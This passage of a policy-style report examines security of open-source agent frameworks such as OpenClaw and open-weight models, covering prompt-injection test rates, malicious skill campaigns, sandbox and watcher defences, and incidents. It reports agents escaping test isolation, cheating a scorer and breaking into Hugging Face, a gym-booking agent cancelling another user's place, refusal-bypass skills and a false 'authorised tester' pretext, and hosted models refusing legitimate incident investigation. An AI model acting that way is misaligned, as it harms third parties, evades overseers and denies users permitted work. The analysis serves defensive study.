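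The count of 470 depends on how closely researchers have looked as well as on the quality of the code. Researchers search well-known programs more thoroughly, so a framework with three advisories may have had few people examining it. Pirch and colleagues count far fewer flaws for OpenClaw, just over 100, using the CVE database, the public catalogue of software flaws. Five of those were rated critical and 41 high. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, most of the OpenClaw flaws in the database involve badly stored secrets or excessive privileges.

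### How often attacks succeed

An advisory shows that an attack is possible but gives little idea of how often it would work. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases against OpenClaw and five Chinese products built on it. The tests cover 13 stages of a typical intrusion, from looking around a network to stealing passwords and destroying files. The table gives the overall success rate of the attacks, and the rates for two of the more damaging stages:

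| Framework | Provider | All attacks | Stealing passwords and keys | Sending data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | Open source | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 30% | 21% | 13% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot | 41% | 14% | 0% |
| AutoClaw | Z.ai | 50% | 57% | 13% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 55% | 86% | 80% |

These figures compare combinations of framework and model, because the products did not all use the same model. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in 19% of cases with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and in 24% (50 of 205) with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The rate for KimiClaw, which also used Kimi K2.5, was 41%. Changing the model in OpenClaw made a difference of 5 percentage points, while changing the framework around Kimi K2.5 made a difference of about 17. These results support Grootendorst's view of the framework's importance better than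 the capability benchmarks did, though they cover only two models and two frameworks.

The worst result came from QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model. QClaw runs inside Tencent's security software, and KimiClaw blocks messages that contain certain sensitive words. Neither measure was enough. A word filter can't catch a request that describes the same action in different words.

The headline rates exaggerate the harm in one respect. An attack counts as successful if the agent lists a computer's network connections or running services, which administrators ask for every day. Wang and colleagues classify 43 of the 205 cases as such reconnaissance or discovery. With GPT-5.4 mini, these produced 26 of OpenClaw's 40 failures. Excluding these cases lowers OpenClaw's failure rate from about 20% to 9% and KimiClaw's from 41% to 31%. The researchers count such requests because intruders do make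 them before doing anything worse, but an agent that refused them all would be of little use to an administrator.

Success rates also depend on which attacks the testers choose. OpenClaw's default protections stopped about 80% of attacks in the test by Zheng and colleagues, but only 17% in a separate 47-scenario test that their paper cites. Comparisons within one test are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

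Pirch and colleagues chose attacks that target the framework and depend little on chance. They tried 16 of them on four frameworks with mostly default settings and an open-weight Qwen model, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, Nvidia's protected version of OpenClaw. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, and seven against Nanobot, a deliberately small framework. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw because it lacks the features they exploit, which explains part of its better result.

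When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, although some needed different wording. The only exception they report is that GPT-5.5 did not give one user's data to another within the limits of the test. A better model therefore offers some protection but doesn't replace controls in the framework.

### Malicious skills

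*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of some 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. This is the best-known figure about skills, and Chang, Narajala and Habler of the networking company Cisco quoted it when they announced a free program for scanning skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected the skills in December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com, not from OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub.

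"Vulnerability" is defined very broadly here to include deliberate malware, careless code, and habits that could cause trouble later, such as always installing the newest version of another program. Two thirds of the skills for security testing had a vulnerability by this definition, often because they did what such tools are supposed to do. More worryingly, 5.2%, or about 1,600 skills, had patterns the researchers consider strong signs of malice or an immediate danger.

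When the researchers checked their scanner by hand, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of vulnerable skills is about 27% (26.1 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825), close to the 26.1% that the scanner flagged. The data leave out skills that marketplaces or authors had already deleted, which were probably malicious more often.

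In late January, attackers began uploading skills to ClawHub that looked like tools for cryptocurrency, office work or YouTube. In the instructions, they claimed that the skill needed a helper program and asked the user to install it. On Macs, the program was a known type of malware that steals passwords, chat sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was stored elsewhere on the internet, so ClawHub's current rule that skills contain only text files would not have blocked these skills.

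The security company Koi discovered the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc. By then it had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from the same campaign, as SC Media reported. Other audits gave very different results:

| Audit, early 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
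| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 2% |
| Bitdefender | A sample | Not a count | About 17% |

The later Koi figures come from an update to Koi Security's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). *ClawdPwned* is an academic audit, and Unit 42 reports Bitdefender's figure. The audits were done at different times, while attackers were adding malicious skills to the registry and maintainers were removing them, which may explain much of the disagreement between the figures. The audits also did not share a definition of "malicious".

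The highest total, 1,184, comes from the Chinese security company Antiy, whose response team counted every malicious package it could find in ClawHub's history up to February 5. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* traces all of them to 12 accounts, and 90% to two. A few people could easily flood the registry because anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

The number of people the campaign harmed is much harder to estimate. Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still available after the first clean-up, with 14,285 downloads in total. Automated systems can inflate such counts, and anyone who downloaded a skill still had to install the "helper" by hand. But many of OpenClaw's early users were programmers, who are used to installing extra software to make a tool work.

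ClawHub responded by hiding any skill that three different users report. Automatic scanning also helps, but the scanners look for different things. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub that compared three scanners. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one and 0.69% by all three. One of the scanners looks mainly for known malware, so it is of little use when the harmful part of a skill is a paragraph of plain English.

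### Limiting what the agent may do

Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model as an operating system treats a user who might be tricked. An operating system gives each program only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege, and keeps programs from reading one another's memory, rather than trying to improve the user's judgement. An agent framework would apply the same limits to skills and tools. A weather skill would have no access to email, and a tool that summarises documents could not send anything.

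A policy for the invoice task might look like this:

| Tool | What the framework permits during the task |
|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Messages from November that contain "invoice" |
| Run scripts | In a separate folder, with no network connection |
| Send email | One message, to the accountant's address |
| Anything else | Nothing |

Suppose one invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, and the model follows them. It searches for all mail, but the framework returns only the November invoices. When the model tries to send these to the stranger, the framework checks the address against the policy, blocks the message because the address is not the accountant's, and records the attempt. If the model instead writes a script to upload the invoices, the script fails because it has no network connection, so the stranger still receives nothing even though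 the injection fooled the model.

The policy works only if code outside the model's control enforces it. If the agent could edit the table, an attacker could use injected text to make it do that first, much as attackers could once rewrite OpenClaw's list of approved commands. The framework also has to check the actual email address, since a display name is easy to fake.

Even then, some attacks get through. The hidden text could make the agent change a bank account number in the summary, and the message would still go to the permitted address. A person also has to write the policy or approve one that the framework suggests. Few people would do this for every task, but a general permission to send email would have let the stranger's message through. Pirch and colleagues expect people to get tired of permission requests and accept them all, as they do on phones.

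### NemoClaw and OpenShell

Nvidia's NemoClaw applies several of these ideas without changing OpenClaw. It uses an isolated environment, or sandbox, called OpenShell. Cisco, which builds a security product on top of it, says OpenShell blocks all network connections except those a policy file allows, and that the controls run outside the agent, so the agent can't switch them off.

In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw stopped five of the 16 attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw. An attacker could no longer overwrite the agent's program files, change its configuration, collect stored passwords, read secrets from its environment, or make it fetch a web page of their choice. These are the attacks in which the agent reaches outside its sandbox to the computer or the internet.

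The other 11 mostly take place inside the sandbox. An attacker could still read another user's conversations, alter the agent's memory, tamper with its logs, and have it send messages to strangers through a chat app it was allowed to use. The sandbox protects the computer, but much of what an owner cares about is inside the sandbox because the agent needs it to work. Preventing these attacks requires separation within the OpenClaw framework itself, which NemoClaw does not change. NemoClaw was only about two months old at the time, and Nvidia may have improved it since.

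### A second agent as a guard

Another approach is to have a separate program watch the agent. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of protection. It adds safety rules to the agent's context, installs a plug-in that checks the agent's settings and records its actions, and runs a second OpenClaw agent, the watcher, that only supervises the first. The first agent sends the watcher a live record of its messages and tool calls. If something looks dangerous, the watcher signals the first agent to pause and ask its owner.

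An attacker can tell an agent to delete its own safety skills, but instructions to that agent can't remove the watcher, because it runs as a separate process.

ClawKeeper's developers tested it on 140 attacks of seven kinds, with Z.ai's GLM-5 as the model. It stopped 123 of the attacks, with a rate of 85% to 90% for each kind. Seven other security tools each covered at most three kinds of attack, and stopped between 45% and 70% of the attacks of those kinds.

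The developers designed the test themselves, and with only 20 attacks of each kind, a single case changes the result for that kind by five percentage points. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test doesn't show how often ClawKeeper would interrupt honest work. The watcher is itself a language model that reads text from strangers, so an attacker who knew about it could write an injection aimed at both agents. Someone who sends malicious emails can also try many times, and a watcher that misses one attack in eight will eventually let a harmful one through.

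A watcher can run on the owner's computer or on a company's server, where one watcher can supervise many agents. Running it on a server would let an outside company observe agents that use local models, which otherwise only the owner can do. But the owner has to choose this, and they would give up the privacy that may have been their reason for running the model locally.

Defences against poisoned memory have had mixed success. In the best result *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a defence cut the success rate of attacks through planted notes from 89.2% to 17.5%, but attacks through malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. A skill can contain a program, and once that program runs, careful reading by the model does little to stop the attack.

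### Whether open code helped

OpenClaw's history partly supports the view, familiar from Linux, that public code becomes safer because outsiders can read it. The code was available from November 2025, but the first of the 470 advisories dates from January 31, when the project had just become famous. During those ten weeks, hardly anyone with the right skills had a reason to read the code. Once they did, they found more than six flaws a day.

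The maintainers fixed at least some of the flaws quickly, closing three separate ways around the command policy between February 22 and 24. But they were struggling to keep up, because 150 new advisories arrived in the last 12 days of February while they were still adding the fixes for the previous 73. Because the fixes were public, Suwansathit and colleagues could compare the code before and after each one and identify the habits behind the mistakes, which outsiders can't do for a closed product. Attackers can also read the fixes and use them against anyone who hasn't updated.

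There is much less evidence about how fast owners installed the fixes. Counts of reachable servers don't show this, since a reachable server can be up to date. Companies that run OpenClaw for customers in the cloud, as Moonshot and MiniMax do, can update every copy at once. People who installed it on an old laptop have to update it themselves, and many probably don't follow security news.

ClawHavoc had more to do with the open registry than with open code. An open source framework can have a registry that checks every skill before publishing it, and the main closed coding agents accept skills from anywhere. Anthropic's Claude Code and the command-line versions of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini use the same kind of skill as OpenClaw, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Liu and colleagues examined skills from marketplaces that served these agents before most people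 had heard of OpenClaw. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato showed that a skill for making animated images could secretly install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

Closed agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In 2025, researchers found 24 flaws in AI-assisted programming tools, some of which let attackers use injected text to misuse the tools' own functions. Using a closed model in an open framework doesn't solve the problem either, since Claude models readily acted on planted memories. Some open-weight models do well against prompt injection, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's hijacking tests.

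No test has put OpenClaw and a comparable closed assistant through the same attacks, so it isn't known which is safer overall. The nearest comparison is with five company products built on OpenClaw, and four of them did worse than OpenClaw with either model. A company that sells a closed agent can restrict what the agent may do by default, install fixes without waiting for its customers, and block a malicious skill for everyone. A company that hosts an open source agent can do the same, because these advantages come from running the service rather than from hiding the code.

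## Incident reports: attack and defence with AI agents

The best-documented attack by AI agents so far came from the laboratory of a closed developer, OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running its models broke into Hugging Face, whose staff investigated with an open-weight model because hosted models had refused much of the work. Reports of people misusing open-weight models are fewer and less detailed, partly because such misuse is harder to detect.

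### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company did not know which model the system used, and it informed law enforcement. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, thought people had started the attack and that Hugging Face had stopped it before they got involved themselves.

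On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion, which nobody had ordered. It had been testing several models, including the new GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that customers' requests pass through. The agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have material about the test, and broke in to get it.

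On July 27, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym or a related test. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, they gained more access to Hugging Face's own systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

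The evaluation group METR published an outside investigation the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

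The accounts differ about why the agents broke in. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the answer to their own task, but they had obtained it by cheating and expected the scorer to detect this. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

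OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, although it ran the models on its own computers and could have read everything they wrote. Its security team got an alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. It had also missed a chance on June 27, when staff traced suspicious activity to agents passing messages during an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

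A closed developer can watch and stop its agents, but OpenAI was not using its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools.

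OpenAI also measured how much the software around a model had mattered. In a later test based on ExploitGym, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual framework and standing instructions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But even if the true factor is much smaller, the result matters for open distribution, because people who download a comparable model would have to supply such protections themselves.

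OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which would mean one matches GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and February 2027. But repeating the attack would take more than the weights. The unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack, and the agents behind it used very large amounts of computing power. Someone with one graphics card could not run hundreds of such agents for days, though a government or a well-funded criminal group might be able to.

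### Why the defenders used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the break-in and to investigate it. A language model sorted through security alerts and helped connect the important ones. Staff then wanted AI agents to read the full record of the intruder's actions, which meant giving a model many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code.

Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's technical report, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and helped the staff reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and decode most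 of the material that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The company said that no usage policy restricted the attacker, while the defenders' tools blocked their requests because a filter could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. It recommended that other companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

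Others went further. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said these models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Willison (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Politicians in Washington soon also cited the incident.

Willison was especially annoyed that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to defend against an attack by OpenAI's models. He wrote this five days before Hugging Face disclosed that the models that had refused were Anthropic's. The practical problem was the same, since defenders seldom know whose model is attacking them.

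The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence that attackers can avoid them. These agents had few restrictions because OpenAI had removed them in its own laboratory. A criminal cannot do that to a closed model but can do it to an open-weight one, and may not need to with GLM-5.2, which never refused step-by-step attack work in CAISI's tests. The lack of refusals that made the model useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to intruders, and one incident cannot show which side gains more.

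OpenAI responded to the asymmetry with trusted access, a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Most of the other changes it announced in July and August, such as stronger isolation of tests and faster responses to alerts, concern its own laboratory.

Trusted access would prevent refusals for a company that joined before an attack, but Hugging Face joined afterwards. A company that applies in the middle of an incident may lose critical hours, and many small organisations will never apply. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the customer. In June, the American government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 after reports that users could get around its safeguards.

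Trusted access also does not keep the evidence private. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models to investigate the break-in, it would have sent records of it to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible.

Local models require suitable hardware and people who can run them. Hugging Face had both. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself runs on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers. Many businesses could afford that, but somebody would still have to set the system up and check its conclusions. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, recommends using both local and hosted models and choosing between them by task. The advice to keep using hosted models is more persuasive than the praise for open weights, because DeGrazia teaches a course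 on local models for digital investigations.

For most companies, it is probably sensible to use trusted access for everyday security work and keep a tested local model in reserve. The reserve model does not have to be the best available, because reading logs is easier than finding new flaws.

### Attackers with open models and frameworks

Apart from ClawHavoc, in which criminals targeted the owners of agents, the clearest case of misuse is one that Unit 42 reported at the end of July 2026. An attacker in China had connected Hermes Agent, OpenClaw's closest rival, to a DeepSeek model. The agent found attack code on GitHub and used it against servers exposed to the internet, with little human involvement. Unit 42 judged that the campaign had "limited impacts" but that the agent could carry out an attack from beginning to end.

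According to Breached Company, researchers learned of the operation because the agent, Hermes, accidentally started a web server that published its operator's home directory. The directory contained access keys, lists of targets and logs of the attacks. The identification of the model is unusually reliable because it rests on the operator's own files.

The attacker did not need DeepSeek's public weights because the agent called DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek therefore received every prompt and could have closed the account. The openness of the agent framework, Hermes, mattered more. Hermes has no built-in safety layer, and the attacker had a skill available for getting around a model's refusals.

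The attacker had also set up OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both through a third party's proxy. A news account, *DeepSeek Ran Autonomous Cyberattacks That Claude and OpenAI Safety Controls Blocked*, credits the closed models' safeguards with stopping this attacker. It also reports that the Claude Code history had only ten entries, such as model checks and connection tests. Refusals may have deterred the attacker, or the attacker may have preferred DeepSeek.

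An earlier case followed the same pattern. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered LAMEHUG, malware that a Russian state hacking group was using against Ukrainian government agencies. According to SnailSploit, the malware sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service as it ran. The attackers therefore did not have to install a 32-billion-parameter model on a victim's computer, but an outside company could cut off the malware's access to the model.

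Attackers can also divide the work between models. Deepwatch describes a suspected Chinese state campaign in which the attackers gave DeepSeek the reasoning tasks that Claude would have refused. They then told Claude Code that it was working for an authorised security tester and had it run commands on compromised machines. If this account is right, a false story got past Anthropic's safeguards, and only part of the operation passed through Anthropic's systems. Deepwatch presents some of these details as reported intelligence, so they deserve less confidence than the files Unit 42 recovered.

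JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation, received more attention but is weaker evidence about open weights. Sysdig, a security company, called it the first documented case in which a language model ran an entire extortion attack. Its announcement introduces the attacker only as a large language model, so the case cannot be counted for or against open models. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) disputes the degree of automation and argues that a human was still directing the model. The agent had apparently helped this person carry out the attack, but they seemed unskilled. They stored no keys for unlocking the victims' files and gave no address for payment, so they could not profit from it.

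Other evidence shows that hackers are interested in open-weight models, but not that they have used them in attacks. In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The discussion suggests that word of new open-weight models reaches criminals within days or weeks, though people on such forums talk about many tools they never use.

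### The agent that hacked a gym

The best-known OpenClaw incident arose from ordinary use rather than crime. Andrew Bird, an Australian who works in the AI industry, had an agent book popular gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that when Bird then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list, it found that the software let one member cancel another's place.

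The agent tried this on the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. When Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, it said it could not, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Bird later had it draft an email to the software company explaining the flaw and suggesting repairs.

OpenClaw is open source, but it was running Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could have refused any step. It evidently did not, perhaps because a request to cancel a booking looks ordinary unless one knows whose booking it is. Better model safeguards might have helped, but the surest fix was for the booking software to check who was making the request.

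Most public information about the case comes from Bird. Bird's spring post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, described cancelling other people's bookings as something the agent could do. On August 10, Australia's ABC News reported that the agent had actually removed somebody. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, issued a warning the next day, but ASD (2026) cites the ABC's report rather than an investigation of its own.

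### Who sees the misuse

In the four cases where the model and its operator are best established, a company was running the model:

| Case | Framework or program | Model | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's test system | Closed prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| Server attacks found by Unit 42 | Hermes Agent, open source | DeepSeek, open-weight | DeepSeek |
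| LAMEHUG (2025) | Malware | Qwen, open-weight | Hugging Face's online service |
| Gym bookings | OpenClaw, open source | Claude Opus 4.6, closed | Anthropic |

Attackers may run models locally more often than published reports show. A provider can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds. Google, for example, reported that government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used its Gemini models throughout their attacks in late 2025, according to FIR Risk's *E79*. When a model runs on an attacker's own machine, no provider has such records, and the misuse is discovered only if investigators seize the machine, a victim finds traces of it, or the attacker makes a mistake like the one Hermes made.

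Uneven detection can badly distort a comparison between hosted and local models. Suppose providers discover one in five cases of misuse on their servers, while outsiders discover one in a hundred on private machines. If there were 100 cases of each, the public would hear of 20 hosted cases and one local case. Nobody knows the real rates, so the number of reports cannot show which kind of model people misuse more.

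METR's list of agent incidents contains 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list has a similar limit, since all 44 cases involve agents from major developers. Someone who trains a Qwen agent at home is unlikely to report it to such a list if the agent deletes the wrong folder.

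Investigators often have to guess which model was behind an attack. After the July break-in, Hugging Face suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions were reasonable but wrong. OpenAI identified the model by matching the attack to its own records. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights, no company would have had such records, and Hugging Face might still not know which model was used.

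Even when the model is known, databases can classify the same event differently. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) names the closed model in its title, while Engadget's headline names the open framework. A researcher counting incidents by title would count a closed-system failure from the OECD and an open-system failure from Engadget. The AI Incident Database names both. Its entry rests on two reports, Bird's post and the ABC's story, so the three sources add little independent evidence about what happened.

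Incident reports are most useful for showing that something can happen and how. The Hugging Face case showed that AI agents can break into a real company without anyone directing them to, and both companies confirmed the main facts. It cannot show how often this happens, because there is no count of harmless use to compare it with. DeepSeek's official service alone had 1.54 million daily users of its agent framework in November. If each user gave it one job a day, that would be about 46 million jobs a month, and 100 serious incidents would amount to one in 460,000. Even at that low rate, a single incident could do great harm if it were an attack on a hospital.

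Useful work done with local models is also missing from the record. Hugging Face described its use of GLM-5.2 because a break-in had made it newsworthy. A security team that uses a local model every week to read suspicious files has no reason to announce it and may have good reasons to keep it private.

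## Law and policy: who can intervene when a model runs locally

Once a model runs on its user's own machine, no company or government can switch it off from outside. Companies and governments have to act before the download, or target the people responsible and the services the model uses, such as rented servers and accounts.

Governments have far more power over hosted models than over models that run locally. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next month, and once its weights were public, no such order could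 have cut off access to it.

### Seven points of intervention

**The developer** has the most power to intervene but loses nearly all of it when it releases the weights. Until then it can test the model, filter the training data or keep the weights private. After release it can only enforce the licence. It can sue a company that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to find someone who breaks them at home, and a permissive licence has few terms to enforce.

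**Sites that host weights**, such as Hugging Face, can delete a model, which stops new downloads from that site. If Hugging Face deleted only Alibaba's own files, volunteers' conversions would remain, and these make up nearly all the GGUF versions of Qwen. Hugging Face could search for the conversions by the base model their uploaders named, but some uploaders name none, and copies would remain on other sites and private disks. Deletion would deter beginners more than determined users.

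**Skill marketplaces** can remove a malicious skill and ban its author. This protects honest owners who have not yet installed the skill. It does little to stop an owner who wants to do harm, because anyone can write a skill without using a marketplace.

**Cloud and chip suppliers** have the most control over the use of the largest models. Most people who want to run Kimi K3 must rent servers, which the hosting company can switch off. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fits on a home graphics card, so no hosting company is involved. Chip makers can refuse to sell a card, but it keeps working once sold. Governments use chip controls mainly to slow the training of new models. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Such a rule may affect which models exist next year, but not how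 people use the models they already have.

**Services the agent logs in to** have the same power to intervene whatever model the agent uses. An email provider can limit how many messages an account sends, and a bank can ask for a fingerprint before a payment. The gym's booking software could have refused to let one member cancel another's place. But a service often can't tell an agent from its owner, because the agent uses the owner's password. Services also protect only themselves, and an attacker who searches the internet for badly secured servers, as the operator of Hermes did, may not need an account anywhere.

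**The organisation deploying the agent** can do most of what the provider of a hosted model can. If it knows what it is running, it can record every step, limit the agent's tools and stop the agent. Airbnb told congressional investigators that customised Qwen models on American servers help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so tracking spending on the developers' services would not have revealed this use.

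On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the investigators' report. It warns that companies can rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin, and it groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

**Courts** can act against people who misuse a model, usually after the harm is done. Breaking into a computer is a crime regardless of which model is used. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an executive order of June 2 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to do this, or who use agents to take data unlawfully for a crime. A court can authorize police to seize a suspect's computer and examine any logs the owner kept. But the police must first identify the suspect, which is harder without a provider's records, and a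 suspect abroad may be out of reach.

### How the proposed ban on Chinese models stalled

In 2024 the Commerce Department under President Biden studied open models and saw no need to restrict them yet (Fortune, 2024). The Trump administration came closer to restrictions in 2025, when its officials considered blacklisting several Chinese AI developers, warning American companies about them, and writing supply-chain rules against their models. They also outlined an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared these measures would hurt innovation stopped all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

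In June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived the idea, and by July 20 Axios was reporting that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises what the New York Times learned from officials and people in the industry. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned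 to making American models more competitive.

The administration appears never to have announced a decision. In early August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On November 20 a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear how much support the plan had.

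That account omits Z.ai, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025. Its case suggests that blacklisting does little to stop people using open weights. The list restricts exports to a company, and someone who downloads its published weights exports nothing. Axios wrote that listing a Chinese developer would effectively cut off American access without a licence, yet Hugging Face's staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines in July. A listing may still deter companies with cautious lawyers.

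The proposed ban for cloud companies might have had a similar gap. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without a commercial agreement with the developers. A cloud company could also host published weights without an agreement, unless the ban covered the models as well as business with their developers.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24 Huang shared an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in his first post on X. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The letter does not mention China, but Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that it came about a week after K3's release, when policymakers were raising the possibility of a crackdown.

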